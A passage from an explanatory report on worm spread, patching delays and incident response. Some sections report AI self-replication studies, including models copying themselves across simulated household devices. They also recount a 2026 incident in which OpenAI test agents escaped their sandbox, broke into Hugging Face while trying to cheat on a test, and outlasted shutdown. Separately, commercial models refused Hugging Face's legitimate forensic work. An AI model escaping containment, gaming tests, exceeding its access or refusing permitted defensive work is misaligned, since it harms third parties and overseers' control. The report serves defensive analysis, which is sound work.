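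The researchers chose the weaknesses, so the experiment does not show what share of an ordinary company's machines the worm would infect. Papernot stressed that a person had to start the worm, although it then copied itself without help. David Lie, a professor at the same university who was not directly involved in the study, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures sooner.

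### Worms on household devices

The Toronto worm needed at least some machines with powerful graphics processors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether a worm could work on much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android television boxes. Zhou and Freeman work at the AI company Anthropic, which published the study on 12 October.

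The researchers tested two abilities separately. One was setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware. A small language model, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), succeeded on eight of nine kinds of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a short paragraph would take several minutes.

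The other ability was copying a model from machine to machine. The researchers tested this on eight simulated Android devices with an access point that required no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, completed the sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the devices, so it worked from a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each of them. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

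No small model in the study copied itself across real household devices. The models that could complete the process were too large for the devices, and the small ones made too many mistakes. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small self-copying models may be possible soon afterwards.

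Even then, the spread would be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. They estimated that, at the speed of the television boxes, setting up the 9-billion-parameter model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours, and setting up the larger one would take 71 to 150 hours. If setup were the only delay, a thousandfold increase would take between 12 days and about two months.

As a guide to how far such a worm might spread, the researchers used Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of machines that an attacker controls) that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly television boxes. If 15 devices shared each copy of the larger model, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. The devices' combined computing power would equal that of only about 40 H100s, a type of processor that AI companies use by the thousand.

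Tom's Hardware calculated that a single agent would need 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at the fastest setup speed. The worm would spread much faster than that because its copies would work in parallel. Growing from one copy of the larger model to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. At 71 to 150 hours each, that is 7 to 15 weeks, if every copy succeeds and always finds enough devices. It would probably take longer, because copies would fail and lose devices when owners switched them off. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers called their estimates of speed and reach rough, because they had tested one type of gadget and drawn on one past botnet.

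Zhou and Freeman warn that such a worm would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. But its size might make it easier to find. Slammer was 376 bytes, while even a small model takes up several gigabytes, roughly ten million times as much. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, about a different experiment, thought that moving large models around a monitored company network would produce suspicious traffic, but most homes have nobody watching for it. A worm could instead download its model from a public website, but that would give defenders a central point they could try to block.

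No central switch can stop an infection, so many separate organisations have to contain it. Anthropic suggests that internet providers tell customers when their devices are infected and limit their access to a short list of safe websites. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, providers did this successfully against Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers that cut off access to many major websites in 2016.

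People who had spent years defending networks criticized the study. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, expects self-replicating models to appear but did not find Anthropic's demonstration compelling. The network was simulated, and Engadget called the break-in "trivial". Bailey also objected to comparing the system to a worm, because it split a model across several devices instead of putting a complete copy on each. He expects a real version to install a small program on most devices and direct it from elsewhere. He thinks AI would mainly take over the work of adapting malicious software to each new kind of device, which Mirai's creators had to do themselves.

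Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that the study contained more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, thought Anthropic's timetable was only slightly early. He would have expected to start worrying seriously in the summer of 2027. His estimate is useful because it comes from outside Anthropic, but his company works with AI laboratories. Nobody had independently verified the study when it was published.

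### What a worm could cost

A worm can benefit from AI without carrying a model. A criminal could use an AI model to find a flaw and write the attack, then release an ordinary worm that spreads as fast as Slammer or WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, examined this case, concentrating on worms that encrypt, delete or corrupt data. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and that NotPetya, a worm aimed at Ukraine that spread worldwide in June 2017, caused about $10 billion. They think such attacks could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion with modest changes to the code.

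From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands of machines or more. Better security has since made this much harder. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle is now obtaining an "elite exploit", one that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya support this view, since both appeared within two months of the Shadow Brokers leaking such an exploit. The Toronto worm is a partial exception because it spread using common weaknesses, but it was far slower.

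GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). They asked them to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, using open-weight models without safeguards. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in this scenario as in one where AI had stopped improving. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A separate calculation, based on multiplying the number of attackers by their ability and willingness, gave an increase in expected damage from the first major worm of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

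Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how many states would launch such a worm and how capable middling hackers are. Halstead and Righetti treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level of capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. When Halstead and Righetti wrote, they thought AI had not yet reached that level, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they considered both forecasts conservative.

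## How long software patches take to reach machines

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all spread among machines whose owners had not installed a patch that was already available. The damage from the next worm of this kind will depend largely on how quickly patches reach machines, which is mostly up to the many separate people and companies that own them.

### From the flaw to the restart

| Step | Who controls it | What takes the time |
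|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | Researchers, the software's publisher or an attacker | Flaws can go unnoticed for years |
| Programmers write and test a fix | The publisher | Finding the cause and checking that the fix breaks nothing else |
| The publisher releases the patch | The publisher | Waiting for a scheduled release date |
| An organisation learns that it is affected | Its security staff | Finding every machine that runs the software |
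| The organisation tests and approves the patch | Its technicians and managers | Trial runs, signatures and the wait for a permitted maintenance period |
| Someone installs it | An administrator or an automatic updater | Reaching laptops that are switched off and servers nobody looks after |
| The machine restarts | An administrator or the user | Hospitals and factories cannot stop equipment whenever they like |

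Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives publishers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. It reported that publishers took an average of 52 days to fix these flaws in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. This delay does little harm if no attacker knows about the flaw. Once the patch is out, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out how to attack machines that still run the old one.

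Staff who are told to install a patch may also miss a machine that needs it. In March 2017 the volunteers who maintain Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, released a patch for a serious flaw. Two days later the American credit bureau Equifax told its staff to install it within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on an old website where customers disputed errors in their credit records, and a scan the following week missed the flaw. Attackers broke in through that site in May and stole data on about 147 million people. Equifax had decided to install the patch within two days of its release, but the deployment delay on that site lasted more than four months.

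### What organisations achieve

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers the year from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median time to patch such a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Since most were not fully fixed, the 43-day median presumably covers only those that were.

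One reason for the decline is that the median organisation had 16 flaws from the catalogue to patch, up from 11 a year earlier. The current situation may also be worse than the figures suggest. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*, Verizon gathered its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, so the figures exclude any effect the strongest models of 2026 have had in speeding up attacks or increasing the number of patches needed.

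Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). Of the cases that organisations eventually closed, half were closed within 9 days of detection. This is consistent with Verizon's 43 days for full patching, because a company might patch half its machines in 9 days but take longer to reach the last one.

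The 9-day median was the same as the year before, although the number of cases had grown by 78% to 527 million. Organisations closed more cases than ever, but 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports Verizon's suggestion that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, meaning a limit on any process in which people have to sort flaws by urgency, wait for maintenance periods and approve each change. Qualys' figures offer some support, since between 58% and 63% of cases were still open a week after detection in each of the four years it studied, despite heavy spending on better tools. But Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells software that automates patching and gains if customers believe that people can't keep up. Some organisations also do much better than the average, closing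 63.7 million cases before CISA had listed the flaws, although that was only 12% of the total.

### Why the slow machines matter most

Patches alone can stop a worm only if enough owners install them to reach the coverage threshold, so the time the slower owners take matters more than the median. The table applies this threshold to Qualys' figures for the shares still unpatched at several dates. It estimates how long after CISA lists a flaw the average patching campaign would stop worms of different strengths.

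| R with no patching | Coverage threshold | At the pace of 2023–24 | At the pace of 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 58% | 16 days | 22 days |
| 5 | 80% | 2 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 90% | 5½ months | 9 months |
| 20 | 95% | Just over a year | Well over a year |

These figures are rough because Qualys' curves average many flaws, while a worm may use only one. They also assume that unpatched machines are scattered at random, but these machines often sit together on the same neglected network. Even so, it is clear that a weak worm can be stopped without patching the slowest two fifths of machines, as in the earlier arithmetic on the last responder, while stopping a strong one requires patching nearly all of them.

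The slow machines also take longer to patch than assumed in that arithmetic, because the longer a case in Qualys' data has been open, the less likely organisations are to close it soon. Between the first and fourth weeks after listing, organisations closed half of the remaining cases about every 22 days. Between days 280 and 364, the share still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%. At that pace, closing half of the remaining cases would take about two years.

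Some of these machines run equipment that is too important to stop. Others are too old for the patch, or no one is sure whose job it is to install it. Tenable, another company that supplied data to Verizon, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched in nearly every product category. Tools for software developers had the worst record, followed by software that lets one physical machine run several virtual ones. Qualys found that the median time to close one flaw in Cisco's software for routers and switches was 232 days.

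### When the attack comes before the patch

Defenders sometimes have no chance to patch a flaw before it is attacked. Time to exploit is the time between the publication of a flaw or its patch and the first attack that uses the flaw, and is negative if the attack comes first. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, estimates from its 2025 investigations that the mean was minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018.

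The mean can be negative even when most patches come out before attackers use the flaws. If attackers use nine flaws five days after their patches come out and a tenth 115 days before its patch, the mean is minus seven days, although defenders had five days to act on nine of the ten. Qualys found similar outliers when it tracked 52 flaws. Attackers had used one in Windows 182 days before its publication and one in WinRAR, a program for compressing files, 110 days before. They struck before publication in 26 of the 52 cases and on the same day in three more, which left 23 in which defenders had at least some warning. Qualys chose flaws with well-documented histories, so they may be more serious than most.

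The mean also leaves out every flaw that nobody attacked, which is nearly all of them. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports confirmed attacks on 146 serious flaws newly disclosed in 2025, and puts the share of disclosed flaws that attackers used at 0.8%. A randomly chosen patch therefore probably fixes a flaw that attackers won't use, but organisations rarely know in advance which patches are urgent.

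The date of the first attack is a poor guide to how many attacks followed. Spies who know of an unpublished flaw tend to use it sparingly, because each use risks revealing it. Once the flaw is published, many more attackers can use it. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft released patches in July 2025, according to Help Net Security, and at least three more used it afterwards. Fast patching could have stopped only the later groups. The negative mean is good evidence that patching can't be the only defence, but it doesn't show that patching quickly is pointless.

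An attacker may also have to choose between keeping a flaw secret and spreading a worm quickly. Releasing a worm that uses an unknown flaw would reveal the flaw to every defender within hours, but no machines would be patched against it yet. The software's publisher would have to write a patch while the worm was spreading. If the worm spread as fast as Code Red, it would run out of machines to infect long before anyone could install the patch.

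### Updates that install themselves

Automatic updates remove most of the steps that owners control. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich used Google's visitor records to track which browser versions people used. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the newest version, which Chrome downloaded and installed without asking. Firefox, which asked users to confirm, reached 85%, and Opera, whose users had to download and install the new version themselves, reached 24%. The figures are old and cover only people who were actively browsing, but they compare the same task, updating a browser, under different update methods. Companies in Qualys' latest data had closed fewer than 60% of cases after three weeks.

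Even silent updates usually need a restart, so someone who leaves a browser open for a month may keep running the old version after the new one has downloaded. A flaw patched in one program can also remain in another that shares the code. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Antonio Nappa and colleagues studied ten popular desktop programs and found that when two shared flawed code, one could receive its patch up to 118 days after the other, with a median gap of 11 days.

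Phone updates take longer to reach owners when more companies have to handle them. Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system and sends updates directly to owners. By January 2025, four months after Apple released iOS 18, 68% of active iPhones were running it. Google writes Android, but most phone makers adapt it to their own models before sending it out, and some mobile networks test it again. About six months after its release, Android 15 had reached less than 5% of Android devices. This comparison somewhat understates how quickly Android phones get fixes, because Google can update many components without a new version of the whole system. But fixes to the parts that phone makers control still have to pass through every company in the chain.

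Many household devices never get a patch. In 2020 Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Communication examined 127 home routers and found that 46 had received no security update in the previous year. Makers of cheap cameras and television boxes often stop supporting a model while people are still using it, and some never had a way to update it. Owners usually don't know anything is wrong. If a fifth of the machines a worm can infect never receive the patch, coverage can't exceed 80%, and patching alone can't stop any worm with an R above 5, however fast everyone else patches.

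Sending a patch to every machine at once is fastest, but any mistake in the patch also reaches every machine at once. Publishers therefore often use a staged rollout, sending the update to perhaps 1% of machines, watching for crashes, and then extending it to 10% and finally to everyone. If each pause lasts a day, the last machines wait two days longer, but a fault that shows up on the first day affects only 1% of machines. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike had sent to all its customers at once crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

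A staged rollout also tests a patch far better than most organisations can on their own. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a company that tries the patch on 20 machines has a 2% chance of seeing the fault. A publisher that sends the patch to 1% of 100 million machines should see about 1,000 failures. Organisations may therefore gain little safety by waiting weeks to run their own tests on common software, although they still need to test programs that only they use.

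Two extra days would let the laboratory AI worm described earlier grow about 2.4-fold, which is worth accepting if the alternative is a risk of crashing every hospital's computers at once. A publisher can also shorten the pauses once attacks have begun. Each publisher has this central authority only over its own software. Google can update Chrome on billions of devices but has no power over a Cisco router.

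### Fixes written by AI

AI systems can now find flaws and write patches for them, which shortens the steps before a patch is published. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of code without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, and the systems together found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and the systems could check their work against tests the organisers provided.

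AI-written patches have since gone into ordinary software. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, though researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity and fixed most of them in its next major release.

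Finding flaws faster can overwhelm the people who check the reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links the closure of two bug bounty programmes, which paid for reports of flaws, to a backlog that people could no longer work through. One belonged to cURL, a free data-transfer tool built into a vast number of products, and the other was HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. An AI system that supplies a tested patch with each report reduces this burden, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust it.

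Writing patches faster doesn't shorten the time it takes to install them. If a publisher takes 52 days to write a patch and an organisation takes 43 to install it everywhere, writing the patch in an hour still leaves 43 days. Installation may even take longer, since finding more flaws means more patches to install, and organisations are already falling behind. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) advises security teams to prepare for an influx of patches for this reason. It also says that attackers are using AI to cut the time they take to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

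AI-written patches therefore help some kinds of software more than others. For a browser that updates itself, most of the delay comes before the patch is released, and AI-written patches shorten that part. Every flaw fixed before an attacker finds it is a clear gain. For a server whose owner installs patches once a quarter, each new patch also reveals to attackers a flaw that will stay open for weeks. AI could help here too by finding affected machines and testing patches against the company's own programs, but only if managers let it install patches without waiting for approval. There are few public measurements yet of how often managers allow this, or how often patches installed this way cause failures.

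### Three days for the worst flaws

The US government shortened its own deadlines in 2026. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone low-risk ones. The old rules gave agencies weeks to deal with flaws in the catalogue and required them to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

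Tenable explains that agencies now sort flaws into 16 classes by asking four questions: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, how much control an attack would give them, and whether it can be automated, which matters particularly for worms. Agencies must fix flaws in the most dangerous class within three days.

CISA mainly aims to save time by postponing patches that can wait. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day class, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. This fits the evidence that attackers use very few flaws. But an AI worm that tries many weaknesses in turn, like the one the Toronto team built, could exploit flaws that the agency had reasonably put off fixing.

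A three-day deadline would be far too long if a fast worm were already spreading. It would be short enough against the Toronto worm, which grows less than fourfold in that time, provided that a patch existed and agencies could install it on every affected machine by the deadline. The directive applies only to federal civilian agencies, although FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. CISA can't give the same order to a private hospital or the owner of a home router.

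For the most dangerous class, agencies must also check the machine for signs of a break-in, because a patch does not remove an intruder who got in before it was installed.

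## Containing an intrusion, by people and by machines

Removing an intruder usually takes several people. Most large companies run or hire a security operations centre, a team that watches for signs of attack around the clock. Software on each laptop and server, known as endpoint detection and response, alerts the team to suspicious activity.

### From the alert to the locked account

Suppose an intruder has taken over an employee's laptop and starts copying the passwords held in its memory. The software on the laptop raises an alert within seconds. An analyst then triages the alert, judging whether it is real and how urgent it is. If it looks serious, the centre declares an incident and other people review it, perhaps the head of IT, a lawyer and the manager whose department would lose its computers. Remediation begins only after this review, when technicians disconnect the laptop, lock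 the stolen accounts and search for other machines the intruder has reached.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry by registering a web address, writes on his own website that this chain can take days (MalwareTech, *Machine Speed is a lie*, September 2026). Analysts fall behind because many companies switch on every alert their products offer, which makes real alarms hard to find among the false ones. The centre often has no authority to disconnect anything itself, and managers hesitate to lock a stolen account that an employee or a program is still using. If technicians wipe the laptop but leave the account active, the intruder can log in to another machine, and the analysts have to start again there.

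Many intrusions go unnoticed for far longer than the chain takes. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* reports that the attackers it investigated in 2024 had been inside for a median of 11 days before the victim knew. In 57% of cases, the victim first heard about it from someone else, such as the police, another company or the attacker demanding a ransom.

### Twenty-nine minutes

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine or account to the next. It matters because one technician can deal with an intruder who is still on one laptop. Once the intruder has several machines and a set of passwords, technicians have to find them all, and missing one can let the intruder back in.

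The average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports for criminal intrusions fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion CrowdStrike recorded the attacker copying data out of the network within four minutes.

Hutchins points out that the 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment, not just the analyst's part. Even a company that met this deadline would lose to many attackers, because 29 minutes is only an average. If breakout times follow the exponential distribution used earlier for defenders' delays, the shares look like this:

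| Time from break-in to containment | Intruders who have already moved on |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% |
| 3 minutes | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 29% |
| 29 minutes | 63% |
| 1 hour | 87% |

To stop nine in ten intruders on the first machine, a company would therefore need to contain them within about three minutes. Few human teams could triage an alert, declare an incident and agree on what to disconnect in that time.

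A company that fails to stop a ransomware gang before it reaches a second machine may still catch it later, because the gang usually needs an administrator's account before it can lock the whole network. CrowdStrike sells rapid-response tools, so it benefits if customers worry about breakout times.

### Whether faster analysts would help

Several companies now sell AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) to replace the analysts who triage alerts. Hutchins argues that this speeds up the wrong step. If remediation takes 30 minutes and the attacker needs 29, the attacker wins even if an AI system triages the alert in a millisecond. If triage takes an hour, declaring and reviewing the incident takes four, and remediation takes one, then cutting triage to a minute still leaves a total response time of about five hours.

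Hutchins also disputes that AI has made attackers faster. He says AI-driven attacks remain extremely rare, because criminals already succeed often enough with ordinary tools and can cheaply rent whatever they lack. Breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks by criminals who use AI, but Hutchins found little evidence that AI had made breakouts faster. The trend doesn't settle whether AI is responsible. The largest yearly fall in breakout times, about 40%, came in 2025, when AI tools were far better, but attackers could also have improved for other reasons.

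His evidence about what AI can do is weaker. He cites a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network with deliberate flaws and no defenders. The model took over the whole network in only 3 of 10 attempts, and Hutchins estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000. By the time he wrote, OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company that had defenders. That intrusion shows that a model's failures in a test can be a poor guide to what the next model will do. It was an accident, though, so it doesn't show that criminals have begun to use such agents widely.

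People who want AI to run more of the defence emphasise how persistent AI attackers are. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*, a commentary published before Hutchins's essay, argues that a human attacker must decide how long to pursue each lead, while an agent can keep trying for days through thousands of failures. Defenders then have far more evidence to examine. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, reached a similar view. Willison (2026) quotes its conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

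The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Hutchins also wants machines to act without waiting for people. He would have a laptop's software disconnect the laptop as soon as someone starts copying passwords from its memory, which honest users almost never do by accident. A fixed rule can handle that case without AI. An intrusion is harder to handle when it produces many faint signals, each of which could be innocent. A person or a program has to connect those signals before a rule can apply, and AI may be most useful for that.

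### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents running the models got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

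| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a test in which agents are doing this again, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to shut down a system the agents have taken over |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests |
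| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that run its public service |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it |
| 19 July | A further alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the link |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" but gives no exact time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face therefore probably recognised the attack that Monday, or on the Sunday at the earliest, one to two days after the agents entered on the Saturday.

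The company's software had raised alerts sooner. In its announcement, Hugging Face credits a language model with sorting through security alerts and connecting the ones that revealed the attack. But noze, summarising the company's later and more detailed account, reports that several systems raised alerts during the attack and nobody treated them as urgent enough. Both accounts can be true if the model connected the alerts late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

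The agents gained administrator-level control in several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together, less than 13 hours after running their first command on one Hugging Face machine. By noze's timings, this was about 39 hours before the security team shut them out. The agents downloaded four private collections of code and some restricted data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

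The damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test, and an attacker who wanted to cause damage could have done far more in 39 hours. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, noticed that whenever the agents sent the company's cloud service a command that could destroy something, they used a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

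Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before OpenAI knew they had been there. OpenAI was in a much stronger position to stop them, because it owned the computers and could end any test without another organisation's agreement. It had also received warnings. Its staff investigated on 27 June, traced the activity to the test and advised that stopping it was not necessary. On 5 July they acted within a day, but the tests resumed two days later, and on 8 July agents found another way onto the internet. Having a single authority did not prevent a long delay, because the people with that authority did not recognise what they were seeing. OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

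Defenders may have had an even earlier chance to stop the intrusion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a researcher independent of both companies, found evidence months later that agents had probed the site on 13 May through two hijacked user accounts. There was no sign that they got in.

But Hugging Face could protect only itself. Its action on 13 July did not stop the agents inside OpenAI, which gained further control over OpenAI's systems on 19 July. That activity set off the alert that OpenAI followed up. If there had been a hundred targets, each would have had to notice the agents and shut them out separately until OpenAI stopped the tests.

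The two companies also took time to compare what they knew. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found some of Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files and told the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If the companies had compared those details on 17 July, they might have found the link before the agents' activity on 19 July. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

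Carrying out the response also took time. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it began investigating the alert, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down everything using that family of experimental models. But on 29 July it found another version still running.

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and did not copy their models onto Hugging Face's, so they were not a worm. Their number depended on how many tests OpenAI started, so R has no clear meaning for such an attack. OpenAI could end it by stopping the tests, but nobody has that power over a worm that carries an open-weight model. The incident is good evidence of how long detection and decisions can take, but little evidence of whether separate defenders could stop something that spreads by itself.

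Hugging Face also lost time because the commercial AI models it first asked to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers, and finished in hours what it says would usually have taken days. An independent defender who relies on another company's model can lose access to it during an attack. Hugging Face advises others to have their own model ready beforehand.

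### Letting the software disconnect the machine

Most endpoint software can automatically disconnect a machine from the network. Hutchins, writing on MalwareTech, recommends using this feature for alerts that are rarely false, and locking the user's accounts at the same time. He accepts that this will sometimes interrupt innocent users, arguing that an administrator can reconnect a laptop but can't undo a ransomware attack on the network.

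Whether automatic disconnection is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong and how much work is lost each time. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and the software wrongly disconnects each one once every ten years, which is about three mistakes a day. If each mistake wastes an hour of work, the company loses 1,000 hours a year. Suppose also that ransomware would otherwise stop every computer for a 40-hour week once in 20 years, an average loss of 20,000 hours a year. The software is then worth having if it prevents more than one in twenty of those attacks.

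Mistakenly disconnecting a machine that keeps a patient alive or controls a power station, even once, could be worse than the intrusion. Those machines need a different rule, or a person who can decide at once. On an ordinary laptop, a doubtful alert can trigger a milder response than disconnection, such as making the user log in again.

Automatic responses also let an attacker make a company disconnect its own computers by imitating the signs of a break-in. A faulty rule can do the same by accident, and if many companies receive it from one supplier, they may all go offline at once, as many did after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. The risk is greatest when defenders act on one another's alarms, because one false alarm, whether deliberate or from a broken detector, can then shut down thousands of networks that nobody has attacked.

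### How fast a quarantine would have to be

Defenders may need to act on one another's alarms against a fast worm, because most of them will be infected before they could notice it themselves. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), David Moore, Colleen Shannon and colleagues simulated two kinds of automatic containment to find out how quickly and how widely such a response would have to work. In address blacklisting, networks refuse all traffic from each machine that someone has identified as infected. In content filtering, they refuse traffic from any machine if it contains the worm's recognisable code.

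The simulations used a worm modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each copy trying ten addresses per second. If every network took part, blacklisting had to block each infected machine within about 20 minutes to keep the worm to a small fraction of the vulnerable machines. For content filtering, the limit was about two hours.

The two deadlines follow from how the worm grows. At ten attempts a second, each copy finds a vulnerable machine about every 20 minutes, so blocking each copy sooner than that keeps R below 1. But defenders have to identify and block every infected machine separately within that time. A content filter works against all copies at once, so only the time since the first infection matters. In two hours the worm grows from one machine to about 400, or 0.1% of the vulnerable ones.

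Faster worms leave defenders much less time. Against Slammer, blacklisting would have had to block each infected machine within the 12 seconds calculated earlier. To limit Slammer to 1% of the 75,000 machines it infected, a content filter would have had to be in place everywhere within about 80 seconds of the first infection. A person could not analyse the worm, write a filter and distribute it in that time.

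Filters' coverage matters as much as their speed. If filters block 90% of a worm's attempts and nobody disconnects the infected machines, the worm still spreads at a tenth of its original speed. Slammer's doubling time would rise from 8.5 seconds to 85, and it would still infect most of its victims within about half an hour. Moore and colleagues found that filters had to cover nearly all the paths that traffic takes across the internet. The largest internet providers could do this far better than individual customers' networks, because most traffic passes through at least one of those providers.

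Defence by the largest providers would fall between a single guardian and millions of separate owners. Each provider could keep control of its own network, but they would all have to accept the same alarm within minutes. Getting a committee to approve it would take too long, but if they accepted any alarm from any member, one member's mistake could block legitimate traffic almost everywhere.

### Alerts that anyone can check

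Manuel Costa, Jon Crowcroft and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in *Vigilante* (2005). In their system, one computer detects an attack and sends the others an alert that contains proof. The recipients don't have to trust the sender, because each can check the proof itself before acting.

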